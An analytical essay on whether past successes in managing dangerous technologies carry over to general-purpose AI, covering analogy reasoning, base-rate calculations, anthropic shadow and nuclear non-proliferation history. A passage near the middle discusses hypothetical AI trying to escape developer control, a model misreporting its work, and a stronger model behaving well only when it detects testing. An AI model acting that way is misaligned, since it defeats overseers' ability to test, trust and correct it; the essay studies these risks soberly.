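# Whether past successes in managing technologies carry over to general-purpose AI

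## The argument from past success and three objections to it

The argument from past success is that societies will manage artificial intelligence (AI) adequately because they managed earlier dangerous technologies. People who make it usually point to cars, nuclear weapons, aviation, medicines or the internet. It comes up in debates over how strictly and how soon governments should regulate AI.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made a simple version of this argument in a July 2023 essay on his website. In the opening, reproduced by OODA Loop, he granted that AI brings new threats but gave a reason to think people could deal with them: "We've done it before." He wrote that cars, personal computers and the internet had all caused turbulence, and that people had come out better off. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reports that in the same essay Gates credited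 the world's nuclear non-proliferation regime, whatever its faults, with preventing the all-out nuclear war his generation had feared.

### The kind of AI in question

The dispute is mostly about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that perform many kinds of task without a developer building a separate system for each. The best-known examples are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the agents that developers build on top of them, which can run code or use websites over many steps. Unlike a chess program, which is also AI but only plays chess, a large language model can explain a chess opening, translate a lease and write software.

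Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, its model weights. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them little by little with huge amounts of data and computing power until the model performs well. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. In November 2025, he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that programmers write traditional software line by line and can understand every part, whereas developers grow modern AI systems and have little insight into what goes on inside them (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025).

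Once training ends, a model's weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

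1. Dangerous technologies appeared in the past.
2. Societies managed them.
3. AI is a dangerous technology.
4. So societies will probably manage AI.

The word "probably" matters, since no list of past cases could prove anything about a new one. Even the weaker conclusion rests on an unstated assumption that AI resembles the earlier technologies in whatever respects made them manageable. Most of the disagreement is about transfer, or whether a conclusion about one technology holds for another.

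Some critics also reject the premise that societies managed past technologies. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, calls the nuclear past "far from reassuring" because humanity came close to nuclear war several times. Gates emphasizes that nuclear war did not happen in those decades. Both accept that, but they differ over whether a run of near misses counts as management, which depends on what management was supposed to achieve.

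### Three meanings of success

"Managed" can refer to at least three outcomes, and people often slide from one to another.

One kind of success is when governments or scientists stop or delay a technology, so that nobody builds it, few do, or it arrives later than it otherwise would have. Human cloning is an example. A Cosmos magazine article that argues for red lines on AI lists it, along with chemical and biological weapons, among the dangerous technologies that the world has outlawed. The limited spread of nuclear weapons is a partial case, which Asterisk offers as a counterexample to the conventional wisdom that powerful technologies inevitably spread widely.

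A different outcome is that the technology spreads and people use it with few accidents. This counts as success if harm falls to a level the public accepts. Gates's example was the car, which governments allowed but regulated with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws. A technology can meet this standard and still kill people, as cars do in every country with such rules, yet hardly anyone concludes that the car is out of control. A society can live with this standard when each accident is small and people can learn from it, but the standard would not be reassuring if a single accident could be irreversible.

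The last outcome is adaptation, in which the technology spreads and changes how people work or learn, and institutions adjust so that people keep what they valued. Gates's 2023 example was the electronic calculator. CNN (2023) quoted him as saying that some mathematics teachers worried in the 1970s and 1980s that students would stop learning arithmetic, while others embraced the device and taught the thinking behind the arithmetic. Success in this sense required teachers to change their lessons, but it did not require a ban or accident statistics.

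These outcomes are close to independent. The calculator is no evidence that governments could halt a technology if they wanted to, nor does the absence of cloned people suggest that workers will cope with a new machine in the office. Gates's 2023 essay used all three kinds of case to support one conclusion, that the risks of AI are manageable. But in the same essay, as Pringle reported, Gates opposed any attempt to pause AI development temporarily. His conclusion was therefore about safe use and adaptation, and the car and the calculator support it more directly than the non-proliferation regime, which aims to keep a technology out of most countries' hands.

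### Three objections

The objection from many uses challenges the premise that AI is "a dangerous technology" of the same sort as the others on the list. A car has one main use, so a regulator can say in advance what a safe car does, but a general-purpose model may use the same weights to draft a contract and then search a company's network for security holes. Gates came to share this worry. In a second essay, from August 2026, he argued that no existing agency was designed for a technology that affects employment, security, health care, energy and elections all at once, according to a Russian-language summary, RTVI's *Билл Гейтс*. If he is right, AI is less like one more entry on the list than like many entries added at once. The objection is weaker against the hope that societies will adapt to AI, because they adapted to electricity, which also had many uses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash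 Kapoor class AI with electricity in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

The objection from fast development accepts that societies managed earlier technologies but doubts that they can manage AI the same way. Much past management corrected problems after they appeared, as when legislators wrote rules in response to car crashes. That method needs time between the first harm and the worst one. Gates's 2026 essay centred on speed. According to Gulf News' *Bill Gates warns AI could destroy jobs within a decade*, he called comparisons with the move from farm work to office work misleading because that move took generations and created jobs that still required human thought. He expected AI to hit law, medicine, customer service, software and manufacturing within roughly a decade.

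That decade is a forecast, and the Dutch computer users' association HCC disputed the reasoning behind it. *Bill Gates heeft gelijk dat we nu keuzes moeten maken over AI* argues that an invention is not yet a revolution. With steam, electricity and computers, somebody first had to build infrastructure, then businesses reorganised, and only then did daily life change. HCC concedes to Gates that most people already own a phone or computer with an internet connection, so a company can release a model today and have millions of users tomorrow. They still disagree about how quickly firms and public bodies change once the tool is widely available.

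Easy copying is a problem mainly for the conclusion that governments can stop or delay AI. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and the copy works as well as the original. Controls on nuclear weapons could rely on enriched uranium being scarce and hard to make. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no such material to guard, and the developer cannot recall the files as a carmaker recalls a faulty car. This also affects safe use wherever the plan for dealing with accidents is to withdraw the product. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the nuclear analogy risks inflating expectations of how well the international community can control the spread of models.

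This objection applies only to finished systems, though. Bourgon told the Canadian committee that governments could restrict the specialised chips and enormous data centres that developers need to build the most advanced models. Those restrictions would take effect before there is a file to copy.

### A parliamentary exchange

The same committee hearing included a short version of the whole debate. Mr. Hardy, a member of Parliament, told the witnesses, "We've been through this before." He claimed that scientists had once said a person travelling in a car at 100 kilometres an hour would die, and that in the 2000s many people had expected the internet to end work. He asked what was so different now, considering all the technology of the last hundred years.

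Hardy's argument differs from Gates's. Gates said in 2023 that the dangers were real and that people dealt with them, whereas Hardy's examples are of dangers that, on his telling, never existed. If nobody was ever going to die of travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, then nobody managed that risk, and the case is evidence about how reliable alarms are, not how competent governments are. Both arguments can be right, but they need different evidence, and some cases are hard to assign to one or the other. The Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived, is now a standard example of a false alarm. But ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, which is sceptical of talk about superhuman AI, describes it as an engineering fault that took substantial repair work, testing and coordination to fix. On that account, it belongs with Gates's cases rather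 than Hardy's.

Bourgon gave Hardy two answers. He agreed that many people who had warned about past technologies were wrong about the effects, "but some of them were right sometimes", and he named nuclear weapons. This example refutes the claim that warnings are always false, but it doesn't show how often they are true. It is also awkward for Bourgon, because Gates cites nuclear weapons as a danger that the world contained.

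His other answer was that powerful general-purpose systems are "different in kind", because a system that does something like human thinking could automate the process of automation itself, where earlier machines automated one task each. He was describing systems that he expects companies to build, not those on sale in 2025. He told the committee that many current applications need the kind of regulation that most new technologies get, which is close to his opponents' view. So Bourgon accepts the argument from past success for much of today's AI but rejects it for superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the smartest humans at every mental task.

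The other witness, the privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain, gave the argument a practical form. He said that leading jurists have long recommended applying old law to technological revolutions and adapting it case by case, and that Canadian law on copyright, liability, trademarks and data protection already applies to AI. According to Boston Global Forum's *Bill Gates* (2023), Gates similarly wrote in 2023 that societies would need both to adapt old laws and to adopt new ones. Guilmain admitted that he could not define superintelligence and doubted that a moratorium on something nobody could define made sense. He was talking mainly about the systems his clients use, so he and Bourgon contradicted each other less directly than the format of the hearing suggested.

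In 2026, Gates rejected the argument from past success that he had relied on three years earlier. His essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026) calls for planning to start at once, and a reprint under the heading *Guest essay* includes his statement that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he spoke up again because recent improvements in AI had far surpassed his expectations and the industry had passed milestones that it once said would call for more caution.

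### Precedent as a case for restriction

Both optimists and people who want AI restricted cite history. Mr. Thériault, the member of Parliament who proposed the Canadian study, observed that nuclear weapons are "fairly codified and regulated" and that AI is not, which he meant as a reason to act. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, wants governments to apply the lessons of nuclear weapons policy to AI. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an essay on Henry Kissinger's website, recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union found shared interests even while racing each other, such as keeping nuclear weapons from other states and from terrorists. Even Gates, in the essay that calls analogies misleading, proposed a new international organisation modelled on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

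A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists takes an intermediate position. It advises policymakers not to try to lock down AI development but to work on norms of responsible behaviour, such as risk assessments by companies. It derives these norms from successes with other dangerous technologies, and so uses precedent to support safe use rather than stopping development.

Doubt about whether past successes carry over to AI therefore weakens some arguments for AI treaties as well as the optimists' case. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, contends that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that some people regard arms-control analogies as an irrelevant distraction from what is new about AI. If these critics are right, the nuclear record is no reason to expect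 either that an AI treaty would work or that AI will turn out well.

This does not weaken both sides equally, however, because they often use the record to support different claims. An advocate of restriction may only need to show that restriction is possible, and a single well-documented case is strong evidence of that if AI is similar enough in the relevant respect. Someone arguing from past success needs to show that good management is probable, which requires a whole set of cases, including the failures.

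## What a track record can show about a new case

The argument from past success is an argument by analogy, a kind that philosophers do not rate very highly. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of a book on the subject, Easwaran says such arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people typically use them when they do not yet understand a subject well enough to make a more definitive argument. AI is such a subject, so the argument's weakness is not a reason to drop it. But some analogies are much better than others, and there is reasonable agreement about why.

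### Which similarities count

Counting similarities and subtracting differences is not a sound way to judge an analogy, because a real similarity may have nothing to do with the conclusion. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) illustrates this with two relations that obey the same logical rules: "has the same colour as", said of swans, and "has the same length as", said of line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that line segments of equal length do too.

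Some similarities between an old case and a new one count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold hinders life, so the analogy gives more support to the hypothesis of life on ancient Mars. Likewise, an AI system that no army wanted would be less like a nuclear weapon than one that every army wanted, but the nuclear record would give more reason for optimism about it.

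The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that the shared features must be causally connected to the outcome, and that the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, for example, but on her view the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. Bartha thinks her conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. His argument was a good one even though he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods.

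Bartha's own account requires a clear connection, in the old case, between the shared features and the outcome, which he calls prior association. It also requires that nothing known about the new case breaks that connection. Suppose that flying became safe because investigators could work out why each aeroplane crashed and manufacturers could then fix the fault in every aeroplane of that type. An optimist about AI would then have to show that someone can find out why a model failed and that the developer can correct every copy. Pointing out that large companies build both airliners and AI models would add little. A developer can correct every copy of a model that it keeps on its own computers, but not of an open-weight one, so the aviation analogy might hold for some of a company's AI products and fail for others.

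An analogy can also show that an idea deserves investigation, which is a more modest purpose than making a conclusion probable. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans confirmed this. Franklin also ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." Many comparisons between AI and older technologies are best read in this way, and Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that some uses of such comparisons do not require close similarity. The argument from past success is more ambitious because it uses the analogy as grounds for confidence before the outcome for AI is known.

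### Carrying a finding to another population

Researchers in medicine and social science can treat a version of this problem more exactly. A trial shows that a treatment works in one population, and a doctor or government wants to know whether it will work in another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out formal conditions for answering that question, using the example of an imaginary trial in Los Angeles and a target population in New York.

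In their simplest example, New Yorkers are older on average than people in Los Angeles. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researcher can take the effect measured in each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treatment cures an extra 30% of young patients and an extra 10% of old ones. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average effect there is 24%. If 40% of New Yorkers are young, the average effect in New York is 18%. The finding still carries over to New York once the researcher corrects for the difference in age.

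The correction depends on a causal assumption that researchers cannot get from the data alone. Pearl and Bareinboim change the example so that the researchers record language skill instead of age, and find that skill levels differ between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged if the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn language skills earlier in life, but not if the ages differ. The same figures for language skill fit both explanations, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability, their term for what makes such a transfer legitimate, "a causal, not statistical notion".

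One way to judge whether a finding from one population applies to another is to draw a diagram of causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two. By leaving a mechanism unmarked, the researcher claims that it works the same way in both. If the researcher marks every mechanism, nothing learned from one population can support conclusions about the other. Someone who says that AI is unlike anything before it has done roughly this. They then can't use past failures as evidence about AI either, though people who hold this view usually want to.

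Pearl and Bareinboim also complain that the literature on generalizing from studies consists mostly of "threats", or lists of what might go wrong, and seldom states the assumptions under which a result would carry over. They think the reason is partly social, since citing threats looks prudent and stating an assumption invites attack. Much writing on AI and precedent has the same fault, on both sides. AI's many uses, fast development and easy copying are threats in this sense until somebody identifies which mechanism of past management each one disables. Optimists rarely say which mechanism they are relying on.

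Another of their examples bears on proposals to copy old institutions. If a long trial shows that cholesterol levels predict heart disease well, drug companies will rush to sell products that lower cholesterol. Researchers must then work out again how the treatment affects heart disease, now in a population where people control cholesterol directly. Nuclear inspections may similarly have predicted restraint without causing much of it. If governments accepted inspectors because they had already decided to hold back, an AI inspectorate might reproduce a sign of success without its cause. If the inspections themselves made restraint possible, the case for copying them is much stronger. Counting how often inspections and restraint occurred together would not show which explanation is right.

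To judge whether a finding carries over to a new case, one must already know a good deal about how the new case works. But anyone who knew enough to judge this would not need the finding. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. He proposes comparing the two cases only at the steps where they are most likely to differ. For AI, that would mean checking a few specific steps, such as whether investigators can trace a failure to its cause, rather than asking whether AI is "like" aviation.

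### Ten successes and the eleventh case

A simple calculation helps show what a track record can contribute. Suppose that ten dangerous technologies appeared and societies managed all ten, and that every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before looking at the record. The chance of ten successes in a row is then 1 in 11, and the chance of eleven in a row is 1 in 12. After ten successes, the chance of another is therefore 1/12 divided by 1/11, which is 11/12, or about 92%. This is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next case will succeed after n successes in n cases.

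The rule treats AI as another case of the same kind as the past ones. A crude way to allow for differences is to give each past case a weight w between 0 and 1, which changes the formula to (1 + wn)/(2 + wn). If each of the ten cases has a weight of one fifth, the estimate falls to 75%. If the cases are irrelevant, w is zero and the estimate is 50%.

That 50% comes entirely from the starting assumption. The 1 and the 2 in the formula have the same effect as adding two imaginary cases, one success and one failure, to the historical record. Someone who assumed one imaginary success and four failures would start from 20%, and someone who assumed nine successes and one failure would start from 90%. The same ten real successes would then give them quite different estimates.

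| Starting estimate | Ten cases at full weight | Ten cases at one-fifth weight | Ten cases at zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 43% | 20% |
| 50% | 92% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 92% | 90% |

The pessimist and the optimist end up within 22 percentage points of each other if they give the historical record full weight, but they remain 49 points apart if they give it one-fifth weight. In the second case, most of their disagreement is about something other than the record. This may be why exchanging historical examples rarely changes anyone's mind about AI.

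A critic can argue that the record is less relevant to AI, but the table also shows that lowering its weight only moves each estimate back towards its starting point, never below it, because weak evidence for success is not evidence of failure. To argue that people will probably mismanage AI, a critic needs something more, such as past cases that went badly or a specific reason to think that the usual methods will not work on AI.

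The weight is also crude because it treats every difference between technologies as a reason to discount the track record. The Los Angeles example shows that a well-understood difference calls instead for a correction, which could go in either direction. Nobody has measured w, so it would be a mistake to quote the 75% as an estimate, but the calculation is useful for seeing how conclusions depend on assumptions.

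### Which cases to count

The calculation started from a given list of ten cases. Someone has to choose which past cases to compare with AI, called the reference class, and that choice can determine the answer.

One rough list has five technologies that public authorities license or inspect: cars, airliners, lifts, mains electricity and medicines. People use all five today, and the public accepts the level of harm. The base rate of safe use is therefore five out of five, and Laplace's rule gives an 86% chance of safe use in the next case. Another rough list has four materials that firms put into mass use while knowing little about their long-term effects: asbestos, leaded petrol, the industrial chemicals called PCBs, and the CFC gases once common in refrigerators. Governments in most rich countries eventually decided that continued use was unsafe and withdrew them. The base rate here is zero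 out of four, and the same rule gives 17%.

AI could reasonably be put in either class. As Guilmain told the Canadian committee, companies sell it as a product under existing law, and as Bourgon pointed out, they sell it with little insight into what goes on inside it. It also matters what the compiler means by success. If success means stopping a harmful technology, the four materials count as successes, though late ones.

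There is no rule for choosing the right reference class. Taking the narrowest class that fits does not help much, since AI has so many properties that a narrow enough class contains only AI. Averaging over several classes is more honest than choosing one, but it still requires deciding how much each class counts. The work on analogy suggests a better test, which is to prefer the class whose members share the features that produced the outcome. If licensing before sale made medicines safe enough, AI belongs in the same class only to the extent that it is also licensed before sale.

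Even a well-chosen list of past successes can hold less information than its length suggests. Ten technologies managed by the same few rich countries, with the same kind of courts, newspapers and engineering professions, are not ten independent trials. Survey statisticians use a formula to correct for a similar problem when they interview several people from one household. If the correlation between any two of n cases is r, the list is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. Ten cases with a correlation of one half are therefore equivalent to fewer than two. With this correction, Laplace's rule gives a 74% chance of success in the next case instead of 92%. If each case also counts for only a fifth because the technologies differ from AI, the chance falls to 58%.

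Dependence among past successes does not always weaken the case for optimism. If all ten successes had one cause, such as a competent regulator, and the same regulator will oversee AI with the powers it needs, then the record is good evidence about that regulator, however few independent cases it contains. But successes under shared institutions cannot show how AI would fare in a country that lacks those institutions or in a field where they have no authority.

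### The failures that are missing from the record

Both lists in the example are also distorted by selection effects, which arise because some cases are more likely than others to enter the record. Asbestos and leaded petrol come to mind because they did harm. Hardly anyone thinks to include nylon, which was also a new material that went quickly into mass use. The list of licensed machines errs in the opposite direction because it contains only technologies that people kept. It omits the hydrogen passenger airship, which airlines gave up after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. A more careful search would correct many of these distortions.

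A catastrophe that killed everyone would be harder to correct for, because nobody would be left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes history look safer than it was. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Across 1,000 planets with these odds, eruptions would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would then remain on 550 planets, including the 500 with no eruption, and 1 in 11 of those 550 would have an eruption in its past. Inhabitants who estimated the risk from this frequency would get about 9%, when the true risk is 50%.

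Estimates of an event's risk based on history become less accurate the deadlier the event is. For events certain to wipe out humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that such estimates deserve "no confidence". They wrote mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, although they list nuclear war and AI among the possible threats to humanity's existence. Applied to technology, their argument would mean that we can learn little about the next invention from having survived every one so far, since we could not have observed anything else.

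Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this. He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true risk implies. But long survival is also evidence that the risk is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel in his version of the volcano model, so the observed frequency over a long record is a good guide to the risk. Suppose that an eruption that kills everyone has a 50% chance of happening in each era on 500 planets, and a 1% chance on another 500. After ten eras, people remain on about 452 of the safer planets and, on average, on fewer than one of the dangerous ones. Someone alive at that point should be nearly certain that she lives on a safer planet, even though she could not have observed her own extinction.

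Thomas adds a Martian to the story. She watches Earth from a planet that faces no such danger, so she could have seen Earth's people die out. If she sees them survive for a very long time, she will reasonably conclude that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that the people on Earth have essentially the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion.

He contrasts this with a real case of survivorship bias. A researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. This is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found such people however bad the diet was. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all ten had lived to 100, that would have been good evidence. The difference is how the cases were chosen, and the same test applies to lists of well-managed technologies.

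Thomas's argument needs a premise about how people should reason when the number of people who ever live depends on chance, and he expects some readers to dispute it. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that the simple approach is "probably ok after all", but its author admits a high chance of missing something, given how many clever people accept the original argument. Thomas seems to have the stronger case. If he is right, critics of the argument from past success cannot dismiss humanity's survival as something that people were bound to observe, though they can still question how much it proves.

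### What 80 quiet years prove

The track record of nuclear weapons shows less than one might hope. No country has used one in war since 1945, about 80 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of getting through all 80 without one would have been 0.99^80, or 45%. At 3% a year, it would have been 9%. The record therefore doesn't rule out a 1% annual risk, which few people would call well managed, since it would mean a 55% chance of nuclear war over the next 80 years.

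Eighty years without a war is strong evidence against a high annual risk, but it does little to distinguish a small risk from a very small one. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of going 80 years without a war would be about 1 in 5,000. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 92%, only about twice what it would be at 1%. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, 80 years without an event rule out only annual risks above about 3.7%.

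Longer records are much more informative. Thomas cites a calculation about natural extinction risk based on the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. No modern technology has a comparable record, and general-purpose AI has a shorter history than nuclear weapons.

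Even if the risk of nuclear war has been low, careful management may not be the reason. Eighty years without one could also be due to luck, or to leaders who never wanted such a war. Near misses help distinguish these explanations because they provide evidence about the risk that a count of years without war leaves out.

### How good the record has to be

Whether a 92% success rate is good news depends on what happens in the other 8% of cases. When a bridge collapses, people die, but engineers find the fault and build safer bridges afterward, so past disasters helped produce later safety. If a single failure could leave no chance to recover, the same success rate would be alarming.

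The number of attempts matters too. Suppose developers release 100 powerful AI systems, each with an independent 99% chance of causing no irreversible disaster. The chance that all 100 releases go well is only 37%. For that chance to reach 90%, each release would need a success rate of about 99.9%. Under Laplace's rule, supporting that rate for the next case would take 998 successes in a row, all fully relevant and independent. There have not been 998 dangerous technologies, so confidence at this level would have to come mainly from other evidence, such as tests of the systems themselves or an understanding of how they work.

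Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity gets only one try at controlling superhuman AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their broader claim that, by default, people will lose control of such an AI, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival. Developers can test their methods of control on systems too weak to overpower anyone. The methods must then work on the first system strong enough to do so, which differs from the earlier ones in exactly the respect that matters. If they fail, nobody gets to find the fault and try again. Engineers who send a probe into deep space face a mild version of this problem. They can test the probe on the ground but can't bring it back for repairs, and they do lose probes.

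If this is right, most of the usual precedents fail Bartha's test. People made cars and aeroplanes safer by learning from crashes, but with superhuman AI, early failures would not lead to later safety.

Critics reply that AI failures vary in severity. A model can invent a court case, leak a customer's records, delete a company's files or help a criminal break into a network, and none of these would end the world. Each failure gives developers something to study and governments a reason to act. A system might also try to escape its developers' control while it is still weak enough for them to stop it. On this view, people will get many tries as the stakes gradually rise, and AI looks more like the technologies they learned to manage.

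Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about the strongest AI systems, so the fact that many AI failures are small does not by itself answer them. It also matters whether the small failures have the same causes as a large one would have. Suppose a model misreports its own work because of a flaw in training, and correcting the flaw also makes much stronger models honest. Then each small failure is practice for the large one. But a stronger model might behave well only because it can tell when its developers are testing it. In that case the practice would mislead them, and a clean record on weaker systems would be poor evidence about stronger ones. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, treats the book's case as dependent on open questions, which seems a fair judgement of this part of it.

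The graded view also depends on having enough time between failures to learn from them. Investigators took months or years to study individual air crashes, while aeroplanes of the same type were still flying. If developers release a much stronger model before anyone understands what went wrong with the last one, nobody will have learned from the small failures.

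## Case histories of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, aviation and nuclear power

People learn from failures only if they survive them and have time to act before the next one. Their chances of doing so differed greatly across nuclear weapons, biological weapons, aviation and nuclear power. Governments mostly tried to limit who had nuclear or biological weapons technology, but they wanted aircraft and reactors and tried to make them safer.

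### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first formal plan to control nuclear weapons came in June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. The American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or run every dangerous step in nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and it abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan that December. Without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

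In work that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) blame the failure on Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will consider an AI agreement unfair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in the episode, because for a few years the shock of the bomb led powerful people to consider ideas that would normally have looked naive.

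Governments then settled for a more limited arrangement. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025) describes President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the UN on December 8, 1953, in which he acknowledged that the American nuclear monopoly was over. He wanted other countries to have peaceful nuclear technology, provided they did not use it for weapons. In 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to spread that technology and check how countries used it.

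The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 24 years after Baruch's speech. It let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons, while all other members promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

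### How inspectors account for nuclear material

IAEA inspectors check these promises largely by bookkeeping. A bomb needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither can be mined in usable form. A country has to enrich uranium, usually with centrifuges, or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that few states have ever been able to do either on an industrial scale.

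The accounts resemble those of a warehouse. Suppose a plutonium store starts the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should end the year with 110 kg, but the operator weighs and samples everything and finds 109.6 kg. The missing 0.4 kg is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors repeat some of the measurements and calculate whether measurement error could explain the gap. Between visits, seals on containers and cameras in the building help them tell whether anyone has moved anything.

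The IAEA judges a gap in nuclear material records against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The agency aims to detect a loss of that much plutonium within about a month if it has already been separated from used fuel, because turning it into a bomb would not take much longer.

The uncertainty in the amount of plutonium grows with the size of the plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, even if nobody has stolen anything. Inspectors at such plants therefore have to rely more on cameras and continuous monitoring.

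Bookkeeping also covers only what a government declares. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections of its declared material while it ran a secret enrichment programme. Inspectors uncovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and swab surfaces for traces of uranium, but each country decides whether to accept it.

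The method works as well as it does because fissile material has mass, does not multiply and comes from a small number of large plants. AI also has no equivalent of the line between peaceful and military nuclear work, as Klyman and Piliero point out, though that line is less sharp than they claim. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, which is why diplomats have argued about Iran's centrifuges for more than twenty years. Advocates of AI controls hope that advanced chips will be a similarly controllable input.

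### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them now, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). This is probably the best evidence that governments can keep a technology out of most countries' hands, but how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed is a separate question.

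An essay published by *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, and carried in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, lists why countries stopped their nuclear weapons programmes. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy pressure from the United States, which offered protection and market access and threatened to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of cost. Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes in Iraq and Syria. Inspectors were not the main cause in any of these cases.

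India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first three never joined it. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003, making it the only country to join as a non-nuclear member and then build a bomb. The treaty's record is impressive, but less so than it looks, because a country that intended to build a bomb had good reason not to join.

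Kennedy's figure was also a warning rather than a careful forecast, so the difference between 25 and nine doesn't measure how many countries diplomacy kept from getting nuclear weapons. Many countries may never have wanted them enough to pay for them, whereas almost every government and large company wants AI. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would reproduce the inspections but not the superpower pressure, security guarantees or high cost that seem to have done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

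The nuclear record could also get worse. Schwartz and Horowitz write that arms control agreements built over decades have collapsed. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals.

### Near misses and luck

Limiting the number of nuclear powers is a separate achievement from avoiding nuclear war among them. According to the same essay in Minval, the usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war is that arms talks, hotlines and carefully planned deterrence restrained the United States and the Soviet Union. Luck could also explain the years without incident, so historians look at the occasions when something went wrong.

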